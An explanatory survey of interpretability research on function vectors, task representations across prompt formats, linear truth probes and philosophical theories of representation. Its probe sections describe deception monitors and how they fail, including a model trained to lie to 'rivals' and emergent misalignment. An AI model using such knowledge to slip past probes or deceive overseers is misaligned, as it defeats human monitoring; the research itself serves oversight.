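If the replacement raises the probability of "Cairo" from 0.20 to 0.26, for example, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.06. Todd and colleagues averaged these effects over many prompts and tasks and kept the heads with the highest averages. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept 10 of 448. They used the same ten heads for every task, but the heads' average outputs differ from task to task. A task's function vector is the sum of those averages:

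function vector = sum of ā over the selected heads

The researchers added the vector to the activation at the last token of a prompt such as "Egypt:", about a third of the way through the layers. GPT-J then named the right capital 83% of the time. Averaged over six tasks, the vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the larger Llama 2 70B. These figures exclude questions that the model gets wrong even with ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can bring out.

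The vector seems to do more than make capitals in general more likely. When the researchers converted GPT-J's vector for this task directly into words, the top results were capitals, including Moscow, Bangkok and Paris. But another vector, built to match the 100 most likely words, scored only 58%. For antonyms, the score fell from 48% to 5%. Function vectors also had little effect when added in late layers, which suggests that they set a task that later layers carry out.

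### How far a function vector can be moved

Todd and colleagues tested whether GPT-J's function vectors also work in prompts unlike the ones they were extracted from, using 20 other formats. With no examples in the prompt, adding the vector raised average accuracy from 6% to 40%, though the accuracy with the vector varied a lot between formats and tasks.

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the country-capital vector it continued with Amsterdam. The vector for translating English words into French sometimes made the model translate the rest of the sentence too, although the examples had shown only single words, so the vector had not exactly captured the task in the examples.

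Some vectors can be combined to make a vector for a new task. To make one for naming the capital of the last country in a list, the researchers took the vector for copying the last item, added the vector for naming the first country's capital, and subtracted the vector for copying the first item. With the combined vector, GPT-J answered correctly 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of the task. The same arithmetic failed for other tasks. For translating the last word in a list into French, accuracy was 6%, compared with 45% with examples.

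### Instructions and examples for the same task

A user can also set the task with an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city". Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) adapted the function-vector method to test whether instructions produce the same internal state as examples do (*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*). They replaced the shuffled examples with text unrelated to the task, including random tokens, Wikipedia passages and instructions for other tasks.

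In the best models, vectors from instructions raised accuracy on prompts without examples or instructions from below 20% to above 50%. These vectors came mostly from different heads than the vectors from examples. The 20 heads with the largest effects for instructions and the 20 for examples had seven in common in the Llama models with 3 billion parameters and four in those with 8 billion, whereas two random sets of 20 heads would share fewer than one on average. The top instruction heads also had much smaller average effects than the top example heads, so instructions seem to rely on contributions spread over more of the network.

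If the two vectors carry different information, adding both should work better than adding either alone, and it usually did. The improvement could also come from a stronger intervention, so Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice as a control. In some models this worked about as well as adding both vectors, so part of the benefit came from strength alone. The control did less well when the test prompts differed in kind from those the vector came from, which is some evidence that the two vectors complement each other.

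Such controls matter because a change in behaviour after an intervention doesn't show which part of the intervention caused it. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, removed the learned filter from a method for steering a model's personality and found no consistent difference in how strongly the traits appeared.

A further test combined heads found with one kind of prompt and activations recorded from the other. All the combinations did worse than ordinary function vectors. In most cases, performance dropped less when instruction heads were combined with activations from examples than when example heads were combined with activations from instructions. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt use partly overlapping mechanisms, but acknowledge that their method could have missed a common representation.

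### Heads whose output names the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found such a common representation by selecting heads differently. They converted each head's output into words and looked for heads whose top words described the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, one head's output gave words for "cities" after both "The capital city of Japan is" and "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The second prompt doesn't contain the word "city", so the head cannot simply have copied it there.

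On average, 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and examples. The criterion was loose, because a head qualified if one of its ten top words matched a list of task words on at least 10% of prompts. The causal test is therefore more persuasive. Yang and colleagues copied the heads' average outputs into a prompt that contained only "Japan:" and strengthened them. Accuracy rose by a similar amount whether the outputs came from instructions or from examples. Copying outputs from prompts about Japan's currency into the same heads did not have this effect.

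These heads may also help explain why a model does much better with some wordings than others. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on antonyms varied by up to a factor of four across prompts that set the same task. The heads were more active on prompts the model answered correctly, and strengthening them corrected some of the wrong answers. On this account, a badly worded prompt can produce the right state too weakly, so another tendency, such as free association, determines the answer.

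This result is compatible with that of Davidson and colleagues, because they ranked heads by their effects on the answer, while Yang and colleagues looked for readable words. The heads that name the task are mostly different from those that make up function vectors. Copying the task-naming heads recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. A model can therefore have a state that instructions and examples share, and other states that depend on how the user set the task.

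### A state that appears just before the answer

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found that task representations were intermittent across a prompt with several examples, rather than building up gradually and staying in place, even though the task stayed the same throughout. Their prompts repeated the form "Q: Germany A: Berlin" with new pairs. They extracted task vectors from every formatting token, including the letters, colons and line breaks, in open Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

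Vectors from the colon just before the answer transferred well on most tasks, but those from the other formatting tokens, copied to the matching place in a new prompt, usually restored almost nothing. Yet once the prompt had included one full example, simple classifiers could identify the task almost perfectly from the activations at nearly all of these tokens. They could also do this for a set of list-editing tasks that shared the same vocabulary, so they were not just recognising typical words.

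A classifier can read information that the model does not use, which is also a problem for truth probes. Here, though, readable and usable states were not completely separate. When Li and colleagues took the activation at the colon after "Q" and inserted it at the colon before the answer, it partly restored performance on some tasks. Some of the information needed for the task may therefore already have been present at the first colon, where it had little effect.

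More examples generally produced better vectors. This fits a conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples before it. But two of the 14 simple tasks, counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words, barely transferred. The models learned both tasks from examples, yet even with 32 examples the vector recovered less than half of their accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires keeping track of intermediate results, which one activation at one token may not be able to do.

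Vectors also lost their effect over longer answers. When a prompt asked for an antonym, then a country's capital, then a French translation, the vector from the colon determined only the first answer. States for the later parts formed at the commas between the answers. Copying a state from the matching comma restored the next answer in 20% to 46% of cases, depending on the model, but almost never the one after that. Qwen3, a second family of models, showed the same overall pattern, including with function vectors, which the researchers couldn't get to work in Gemma 3.

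Models may also represent unfamiliar tasks differently from familiar ones. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) compares sequences from tasks in the training distribution with sequences from outside it. On familiar tasks, the model's state was mainly a mixture of learned task vectors, and this mixture approached the correct vector as the sequence grew longer. The model could often do well on unfamiliar tasks too, but it relied on a separate set of directions in its activations, which appeared only when training had included enough different tasks. A task vector extracted from a familiar task may therefore be a poor guide to how the model handles a new one.

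### One concept in three formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether a model represents a relation such as "opposite of" in the same way when the prompt's format changes. They used seven concepts, including antonyms, causes and plurals, and presented each in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

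Cosine similarity, used here to compare activations, is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. Within a format, even function vectors for different concepts were similar, averaging 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. It made no difference whether the multiple-choice answer was a letter or a word.

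The researchers then searched for heads that did respond to the concept. They compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts from a set of 1,050, and scored the head highly if its outputs were more alike when the two prompts shared a concept, whatever their format. They call the sum of the best heads' outputs a concept vector. In all four models, the top five heads for the concept vector and the top five for the function vector had none in common, and the top 20 for each shared at most four.

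Opiełka and colleagues used ambiguous prompts to test what each kind of vector does. One prompt gave Llama 3.1 70B three pairs of English antonyms, two translations from English to French, and then the word "salty". Without intervention, the model's most likely first token was "sa" (49%), the start of the French word for salty, while "sweet" had 2%. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added an antonym vector.

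| Prompts that the antonym vector came from | With function vector | With concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open questions | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open questions | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from French prompts pushed the model towards French words for "sweet", such as "sucré" and "doux". The one from multiple-choice prompts pushed it towards an opening bracket, as if it were starting an answer such as "(a)" or "(b)". The concept vector pushed the model towards "sweet" in all three cases.

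Function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French words almost as much as those from French prompts, so the effect was not specific to French prompts. The function vector seems to have encoded something like "answer in a foreign language", with the prompt determining which language. The effect of concept vectors, by contrast, followed the language of the test prompt. When the test prompts were in Spanish, a concept vector from English prompts made Spanish antonyms more likely.

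"Salty" may be a favourable example, because the researchers chose the strength of the intervention using antonym prompts. Across all concepts, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched. Concept vectors had smaller effects that were more consistent between formats, but they did almost nothing in prompts with no examples, where the model had no other sign of the task. Concept vectors seem able to strengthen a task that is already evident from the prompt, but not to introduce one.

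### What nearly perpendicular vectors can share

Function vectors for one concept can share a part across formats even when their cosine similarity is low. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a concept part of length 1 and a format part of length 3, with all the different parts perpendicular to one another. Two vectors for the same concept in different formats then have a cosine similarity of 1/10, or 0.10, even though their concept parts are identical. Two vectors for different concepts in the same format have a similarity of 9/10, or 0.90. Opiełka and colleagues found similarities close to these, so their results don't rule out a shared concept part.

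Their own experiments suggest some sharing of this kind. They copied the outputs of attention heads from prompts in one format into prompts in another and measured the effect on the answer. Copying a single head's output from multiple-choice to open-ended English questions raised the probability of the correct answer by up to 0.23 on average, but copying in the other direction raised it by at most 0.02. In every combination of formats, the five most effective heads included at least one function-vector head and no concept-vector heads.

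Similarity also poorly predicts whether a vector will work in a new format, so only an intervention can show whether two states have the same function. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tests function vectors across many prompt templates and finds that their cosine similarity explains almost none of the variation in transfer after controlling for the task. An earlier correlation between similarity and transfer disappeared with four times as many tasks.

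The same paper reports that models can respond differently to a function vector. In Mistral, the vector strongly changed which answer the middle layers favoured, while in Llama and Gemma it sometimes barely changed it, though the final answers were just as good. The vectors could also steer a model to the right answer on tasks where that answer could not be read from any layer beforehand.

These experiments give good evidence that the same behaviour can come from different internal states. A model that names capitals correctly after an instruction and after a list of examples may have used different heads in each case, and one that gives antonyms in two formats may use the same heads but get different outputs from them. Equal scores in two contexts therefore do not show that one task representation transferred between them.

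The concept vectors also suggest that a model can have a fairly abstract state that is not the main cause of its answers. The causal score tests heads one at a time, so it could miss heads that only work together. But the concept vector adds several heads' outputs in most of the models, and it still fails to set a task on its own. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads might detect the task and pass it on to the heads that carry it out, or might be a backup that matters only when the main mechanism fails. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Philosophers of mind discuss the separate question of whether a state that responds to antonyms in three formats stands for the concept of an antonym.

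### Longer tasks and larger models

Nearly all these tasks have answers of one or a few words, and most require only a single fact or a simple change to a word. Li and colleagues' results on lists and counting suggest that the methods work less well as tasks become longer. A model that repairs software over thousands of tokens may have to rebuild its representation of the task many times or spread it over many positions. Copying a single activation would then miss most of it.

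The largest models in the experiments on function and concept vectors had about 70 billion parameters and are far weaker than the strongest systems of late 2026. Function vectors were not obviously more abstract in larger models. Vectors from French prompts clearly pushed the larger Llama and Qwen models towards French answers, but barely did so in the smaller ones.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) is the nearest comparable work on stronger models, including Claude models up to Opus 4.1, but it studies single concepts rather than tasks. When researchers told a model to think about a word while writing something else, its activations represented that word more strongly than usual. This representation lasted through the final layer in the older Claude 3 models, but in Opus 4 and 4.1 it had faded by that layer and had effectively no influence on the text. So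 a stronger model can also hold a state that does not show in its output, though this finding doesn't establish whether its task representations depend on the format of the prompt.

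## Whether an internal direction keeps its meaning when the context changes

Developers want to monitor a model's internal states during use, for example to catch it asserting something that its activations represent as false. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations from simple prompts and then apply to real conversations. This works only if the state the probe detects represents the same thing in both settings.

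### What a linear probe assumes

A linear probe turns an activation x into one score:

score = w · x + b

The weights w form a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far x lies along it. To train a truth probe, researchers run a model on statements labelled true or false and record an activation for each, often at the last token. Logistic regression then picks the w and b that give true statements a high probability of being true and false statements a low one. A simpler method sets w to the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

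According to *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), this assumes that there is a single direction along which the score rises with the presence of the property for any input. Training can check this assumption only for the kinds of input in the training data.

Researchers usually evaluate probes by AUROC, the measure called AUC in the X-ray studies, with true and false statements in place of sick and healthy patients. If two true statements score 3 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and 0, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one, so reversing the sign of the scores would raise the AUROC to 1.

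Some truth directions still work after large changes. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one on Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and Spanish translations along with their negations. The paper then applied the direction unchanged to 15 fine-tuned versions of the model, where its AUROC on other statements was between 0.94 and 1.00.

Other probes fail when the format changes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) trained probes on plain text and tested them on similar statements in chat format. In Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 but no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks did not generalise well to long ones.

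### Opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a truth direction stays the same within a single conversation. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" The correct answer was "yes" as often as "no", so a probe could not succeed by recognising the word "yes".

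The researchers filled in each answer as if the model had given it, recorded the activation at that word, and trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers. They summarised its performance on other questions with a margin:

margin = Σ [ φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻) ]

Here φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ is the non-factual one. If "no" scores 2 and "yes" scores −3 on the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation lowered both scores by 4, the question would still add 5. Its contribution becomes negative only if the non-factual answer scores higher than the factual one.

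In the first test, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples followed, and in one the model agreed that the Earth is larger than the sun. After these three exchanges, the margin was negative and a similar probe for ethical answers had also reversed. The model's own accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

The probe may have learned to recognise the answer the model is supposed to give rather than the factual answer, since the two are the same in ordinary prompts. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions together, labelling the same answers as factual in both.

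### Conversations that reversed the new probe

The researchers then replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. After each conversation, the new probe still gave roughly the usual margin on general facts, but its margin on questions about the conversation's topic became negative.

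The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives their accuracy.

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

The chakras result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because the consciousness questions include "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences) and the scoring counts "no" as the factual answer, which some philosophers would dispute.

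The margin also reversed when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, so the result did not depend on replaying someone else's words. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Adding an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies partly undid the reversal in the chakras conversation.

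Stories moved the margin much less than the conversations did. When the user asked for science fiction and the model supplied a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin barely moved. A story about a language model that becomes conscious moved it somewhat more. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the activations follow the role the model is playing, and that its underlying knowledge has not changed. The comparison with fiction supports this, although the stories differed from the conversations in wording as well as framing.

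The study covers only a few conversations. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, so it may grow with model size. However, the researchers did not test any models as capable as the leading systems of late 2026.

### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

A model can still represent the truth even when a probe for it reverses. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a model knows a secret bit and should tell an ally its true value and a rival the false one.

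| Listener | Secret bit (the truth) | Prescribed answer | In the ally-only training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | No |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | No |

In the two ally rows, the truth and the prescribed answer are the same. A probe trained only on those rows could be detecting either one, and testing it on more allies would not show which. In the rival rows the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the truth and for the prescribed answer add up to 1.

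Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it gave every rival a false answer. When the model answered rivals, a probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on all four rows scored 1.000 on the same activations.

The second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may account for some of the improvement. But the activations must also have carried information about the bit beyond the prescribed answer and the listener's identity, because a linear probe couldn't match the truth by combining only those two. It would need a positive weight on the prescribed answer for allies and a negative one for rivals, but a linear probe uses the same weight for both.

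That information could have been copied from the prompt, which stated the bit, so Jayabahu ran a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both listeners was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, so the model had apparently computed the answer.

Retraining a probe for each context can also make a direction seem to change when it hasn't. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 instructions about deceiving rivals. Probes retrained on ally trials for each instruction had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, while a single unchanged probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one instruction, both probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on ally trials, but on rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986.

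This ambiguity could explain the first opposite-day result, but it could not by itself explain the later reversals. Lampinen and colleagues' second probe reversed even though it had seen examples in which the true answer and the requested answer differed. Their training data may still have left another ambiguity. On opposite day, the user openly asks for false answers and nobody argues that they are true, whereas in the chakras conversation the model presents false claims as true. A probe could handle opposite day correctly and still be tracking what the speaker in the conversation would call true. Jayabahu did not test these conversations.

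A result from another model, Qwen2.5-7B, fits this possibility. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on the model's first answers and left it unchanged while the user replied. The probe's score moved with the answer that the model kept.

### True given what came before

A truth probe's score should change when the context affects whether a statement is likely to be true. For example, "the children are wet" is more likely to be true of a picture if an earlier sentence says that the children are playing in water. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested how well probe scores reflect such premises. For one probe on Llama 2 7B, the average probability assigned to a school-science statement was 0.50 with no premises, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting premises.

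Irrelevant premises, including unrelated sentences and strings of random characters, also moved the same probe's output about as much as the real premises did. Training a probe on examples that included premises roughly halved this error, measured relative to the effect of real premises. The reversal after the chakras conversation could therefore be partly a reasonable reading of "true, given what has been said" and partly a reaction to irrelevant text.

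Adding context can also rotate the direction itself. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the direction of the difference between a model's activations for true and false responses to a statement, with and without relevant background text. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the directions with and without the text were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closer together in the middle layers, but never fully aligned. The angle was larger when the text contradicted what the model had learned in training.

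If the difference rotates by an angle θ and keeps its length, a probe aligned with the old direction detects a fraction cos θ of it. The probe's signal falls to half at 60° and to zero at 90°, and its signal reverses sign only beyond 90°.

Role-play alone may not cause a reversal. Sturgeon and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Charles Darwin, and the model always took on the identity. When they tested false statements that the figure would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, the truth probe still placed these close to other false statements.

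This seems to conflict with Lampinen and colleagues' result. The content of the prompts is a likelier reason than the placement of the statements. In the chakras conversation, the model had already made claims of the kind in question, whereas the Darwin prompt only described who the model was supposed to be. Sturgeon and colleagues also put each statement in the user's turn, while the Gemma study put answers in the model's own turn, but moving the statements to the model's turn made little difference.

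Fine-tuning can cause a deeper change. Sturgeon and colleagues put probe scores on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning Llama on a historical character's conversations raised the scores of false beliefs from that character's era by only 0.05. Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful examples makes a model behave badly elsewhere, raised the scores of false claims about historical evils by 0.28. The misaligned model defended 56% of its false claims when challenged, compared with 14% for the historical characters.

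The truth direction had also rotated in the misaligned model, with a cosine similarity of 0.58 between the original and retrained probes. The researchers therefore checked the result with both probes. The original probe showed an equal or larger rise, so a badly chosen probe is unlikely to explain the result.

### Broad and narrow truth directions

A model may have several truth directions, some of which work in more settings than others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on Llama-3.3-70B for each of five kinds of statement, whose truth depended on definitions, observation, logic, a fictional world or ethics. Each probe also worked well on the other four kinds.

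The same probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC of around 0.55, on two kinds of lie. In one, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as a lie in the dataset because it went against the user's request.

A probe trained on this second kind of lie had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, which means it often scored false statements above true ones. It did so at least partly because it had learned that ordering from its training labels.

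One probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists even when probes trained on a single kind of truth miss it. But to do well on the "dishonest" dataset, this probe had to score false statements higher under that prompt, so it can't be tracking literal truth everywhere. It may be closer to tracking whether a statement is appropriate in its context.

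The researchers also found narrow directions. When they removed the shared directions from the activations, new probes could still classify the kind of truth they were trained on but were near chance on the others. So whether or not a probe transfers, the model may have both general and narrow directions.

Two probes can give similar results even when their cosine similarity, the usual measure for comparing them, is low. Suppose activations vary a lot along one axis (a standard deviation of 10) and hardly at all along another (0.1), and two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine similarity is −0.8, which suggests they are nearly opposite, but both scores depend almost entirely on the first axis, so the probes rank statements almost identically. Weighting each axis by its variance gives a similarity of 0.998. In Ying and colleagues' data, such a weighted similarity accounted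 for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

Later training can move internal directions further apart. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama without chatbot training, probes for four of the ordinary kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on the lies that agreed with the user, compared with 0.62 in the chatbot version.

### What is easy to read and what the model computes

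Even a probe that worked in every context would not show how the model reaches its answers. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network trained to output two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The network learned both perfectly, and its last layer performed the same task for each. But in the layer before it, the easy property accounted for more than half of the variation in the activations and the hard one for only about 5%. A researcher looking for the strongest patterns would find the easy property and could miss the hard one.

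Homomorphic encryption is an extreme example, but it proves that a system can use information that no simple probe would find. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. Each intermediate result is also encrypted, so someone without the key can't simply read it, but the final answer is correct once decrypted. Nobody suggests that language models work this way.

Conversely, a probe can find information that has little effect on behaviour. Jayabahu's probe trained on both listeners read the secret bit perfectly in the deceptive Gemma model. But adding the probe's direction to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful at the layers and strengths he tried. In a smaller Llama model, Ying and colleagues found that pushing along the general truth direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while pushing along most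 of the narrow directions increased it.

The same intervention can also have opposite effects in different contexts. Lampinen and colleagues pushed Gemma's activations along one direction at the token just before its answer. With no earlier conversation, this made "yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation it made "no" more likely, but after the consciousness conversation it had much the same effect as with no conversation. The reversed margins came from activations at a different position, so this experiment does not show that the reversed states affect the answers.

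Interventions are better evidence than probes about what a model uses, but researchers normally intervene on states they found with a probe or a similar tool, so they may never test the states the tool missed. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute to the answer.

### An experiment to separate the two explanations

To find out whether the chakras conversation changed Gemma's representation of truth or exposed a badly fitted probe, researchers could train a joint probe on many conversations. In some, the model would sincerely make false claims; in others, it would make true ones; and in others, the user would openly request false answers. The true answer would no longer consistently match the requested answer or what the speaker has been claiming. The joint probe should have as many training examples as the original, and researchers should test both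 on a conversation and topic that neither was trained on.

If the joint probe gave the right ranking for both general facts and the new topic, while the original probe reversed the ranking on the new topic, then the original was badly fitted, because truth could be read along a single direction in both cases.

If the joint probe failed too, the next step would be to train a probe inside the new conversation, on general and topic questions together, and test it on further questions of both kinds. Success would suggest that the model still represented the truth, but along a different direction. Using topic questions alone would prove little, because reversing the sign of the original probe might classify them correctly. Jayabahu found a similar pattern when he moved a probe from the game with a stated bit to the one with a calculated bit. The probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although probes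 retrained on the new game reached 1.000.

If the probe trained inside the conversation classified general facts correctly but not claims about the topic, truth about the topic would no longer be linearly readable at that layer. It might still be encoded in a form that only a more complex probe could read.

To test whether a direction still has the same function, the researchers would also have to push the model's activations along it just before the model answers, both before and after the conversation. The correct answers should be evenly split between "yes" and "no", and each push should be towards the correct answer. Otherwise a general tendency to say "yes" could look like greater truthfulness.

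## What makes a representation stand for the same thing outside training

Suppose a network learned to tell cows from camels using photographs in which every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand. One of its internal states, call it C, makes it answer "cow". After training, we show the network a photograph of a cow on sand, and C stays off. Then we show it a sheep on grass, and C comes on.

A farmer who wanted to count cows would call both answers wrong. Whether C itself is wrong depends on what it stands for, and the training photographs fit several interpretations equally well.

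| If C stands for | Off for a cow on sand | On for a sheep on grass |
|---|---|---|
| a cow | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| a cow on grass | Correct | Mistaken |
| grass | Correct | Correct |

Scoring these answers against the benchmark label "cow" assumes that the top row is correct. Kripke's sceptical argument raises a related doubt about rules, but the theories below are attempts to find something in a system's causes, history or use that makes one row correct.

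### The disjunction problem

The simplest causal theory is that a state stands for whatever causes it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, Jerry Fodor argued in 1984 that such a theory has trouble allowing for mistakes. Suppose a state C is meant to stand for cows, but sheep on grass also turn it on. The sheep are then among its causes, so C stands for "cow or sheep on grass" and its response to the sheep is correct. The same reasoning applies to any other apparent mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, since a disjunction is a statement built with "or".

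*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for interpretability researchers, applies the problem to their work. Suppose a network mistakes a cow at night for a horse, and its "horse" activation comes on. A researcher who looks only at what correlates with that activation will conclude that it means "horse or cow at night" and miss the mistake.

Measuring the information in a system's states more precisely doesn't show what those states represent. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who puts on glasses that flip the image and starts reaching to the wrong side. The person's visual system seems to misrepresent where things are, yet its states carry as much information about the scene as before. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) points out that similarities in how two models arrange their inputs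 don't show what either model represents. Two cow detectors might agree because both recognise cows or because both recognise grass.

One fix is to count only causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. Fodor objected that a state might then stand for "dog under normal conditions" instead of "dog". This is a serious possibility for C, because normal conditions in training included grass, so "cow under normal conditions" would mean "cow on grass".

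Fodor's own solution was that a representation stands for the cause on which its other causes depend. If sheep turn C on only because cows do, and not the other way round, then C stands for cows. But if the network actually responds to green texture, grass would still turn C on even if cows did not. On this theory, C then seems to stand for grass, or even for the pattern of green pixels through which grass affects the network.

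### Dretske's learning period

In Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), a state indicates a condition if, given suitable background circumstances, the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. Indication in this sense can't be mistaken, so Dretske added a learning period to allow for error. A state stands for what it came to indicate while a teacher was training the learner, and it is in error if something else sets it off later.

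Fodor replied that people never clearly stop learning. This objection is weaker for networks, whose training usually ends at a known moment, when the developers freeze the parameters.

Even so, the theory does not determine what C represents. If the network made no mistakes in training, then whenever C was on, there was certainly a cow, grass and a cow on grass, so C indicated all three.

Fodor also asked what would have happened if the network had met a misleading example just before training ended. A sheep on grass would have turned C on then too, so perhaps the network had learned "cow or sheep on grass". Dretske could not answer that the teacher would have corrected this mistake, because that appeals to what the teacher meant, and he wanted to explain how anything comes to have content without assuming minds that already have it.

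Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, observes that real learners make mistakes throughout training, so a realistic theory must relax the requirement of certainty and accept weaker correlations. This brings back the original problem, because a state correlates to some degree with many things, and the theory needs something other than correlation to determine which of them the state represents.

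Dretske recognised a similar difficulty in some ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down to the low-oxygen mud where they thrive. A bar magnet can lead them upwards instead, and they die. The bacteria have made a mistake if their magnets indicate low-oxygen mud, but not if they indicate magnetic north. Similarly, C's function may be to detect cows, or to detect grass as a means of finding cows.

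### Functions that come from a history of success

Ruth Millikan's theory of mental content starts from biological function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier hearts survive and be copied, and a heart that stops still has that function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates the theory with beavers, which slap the water with their tails to make other beavers dive. Diving helped earlier beavers when there was danger, so a splash stands for danger. A splash with no danger nearby still stands for danger, so it is a false alarm, even if false alarms are common.

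Nicholas Shea (2018) developed a related theory in which learning from feedback can also create functions. On his account, an outcome is a "task function" of a system if the system produces it reliably across varied conditions and a process such as evolution or learning has reinforced it. Shea argues that these functions determine which of the system's outputs count as successes.

These theories have a good argument for the top row of the table. Training reinforced the answer "cow" when it matched the label, and people wrote that label because they saw a cow, regardless of the grass. The cow's presence therefore explains why C led to success, so C stands for cows and both of its answers outside training are genuine mistakes.

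The presence of grass is still a problem. Frogs need both flies and oxygen, but defenders of Millikan say a frog's "food" signal doesn't stand for oxygen because only conditions specific to the occasions when the signal occurs count, and oxygen is always there. This reply doesn't exclude grass, which was there exactly when C was on, so the argument has to rest on what caused the labels.

The difference between Karen Neander's version of the theory and Millikan's is clearest in a story by Paul Pietroski about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation makes the kimu respond to red, which they enjoy, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from predators in the valley, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. A kimu that sees a red flag among the predators will still walk over to them. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state stands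 for the absence of predators, whereas on Neander's it stands for red, because evolution can't select a system for responding to something the system can't detect.

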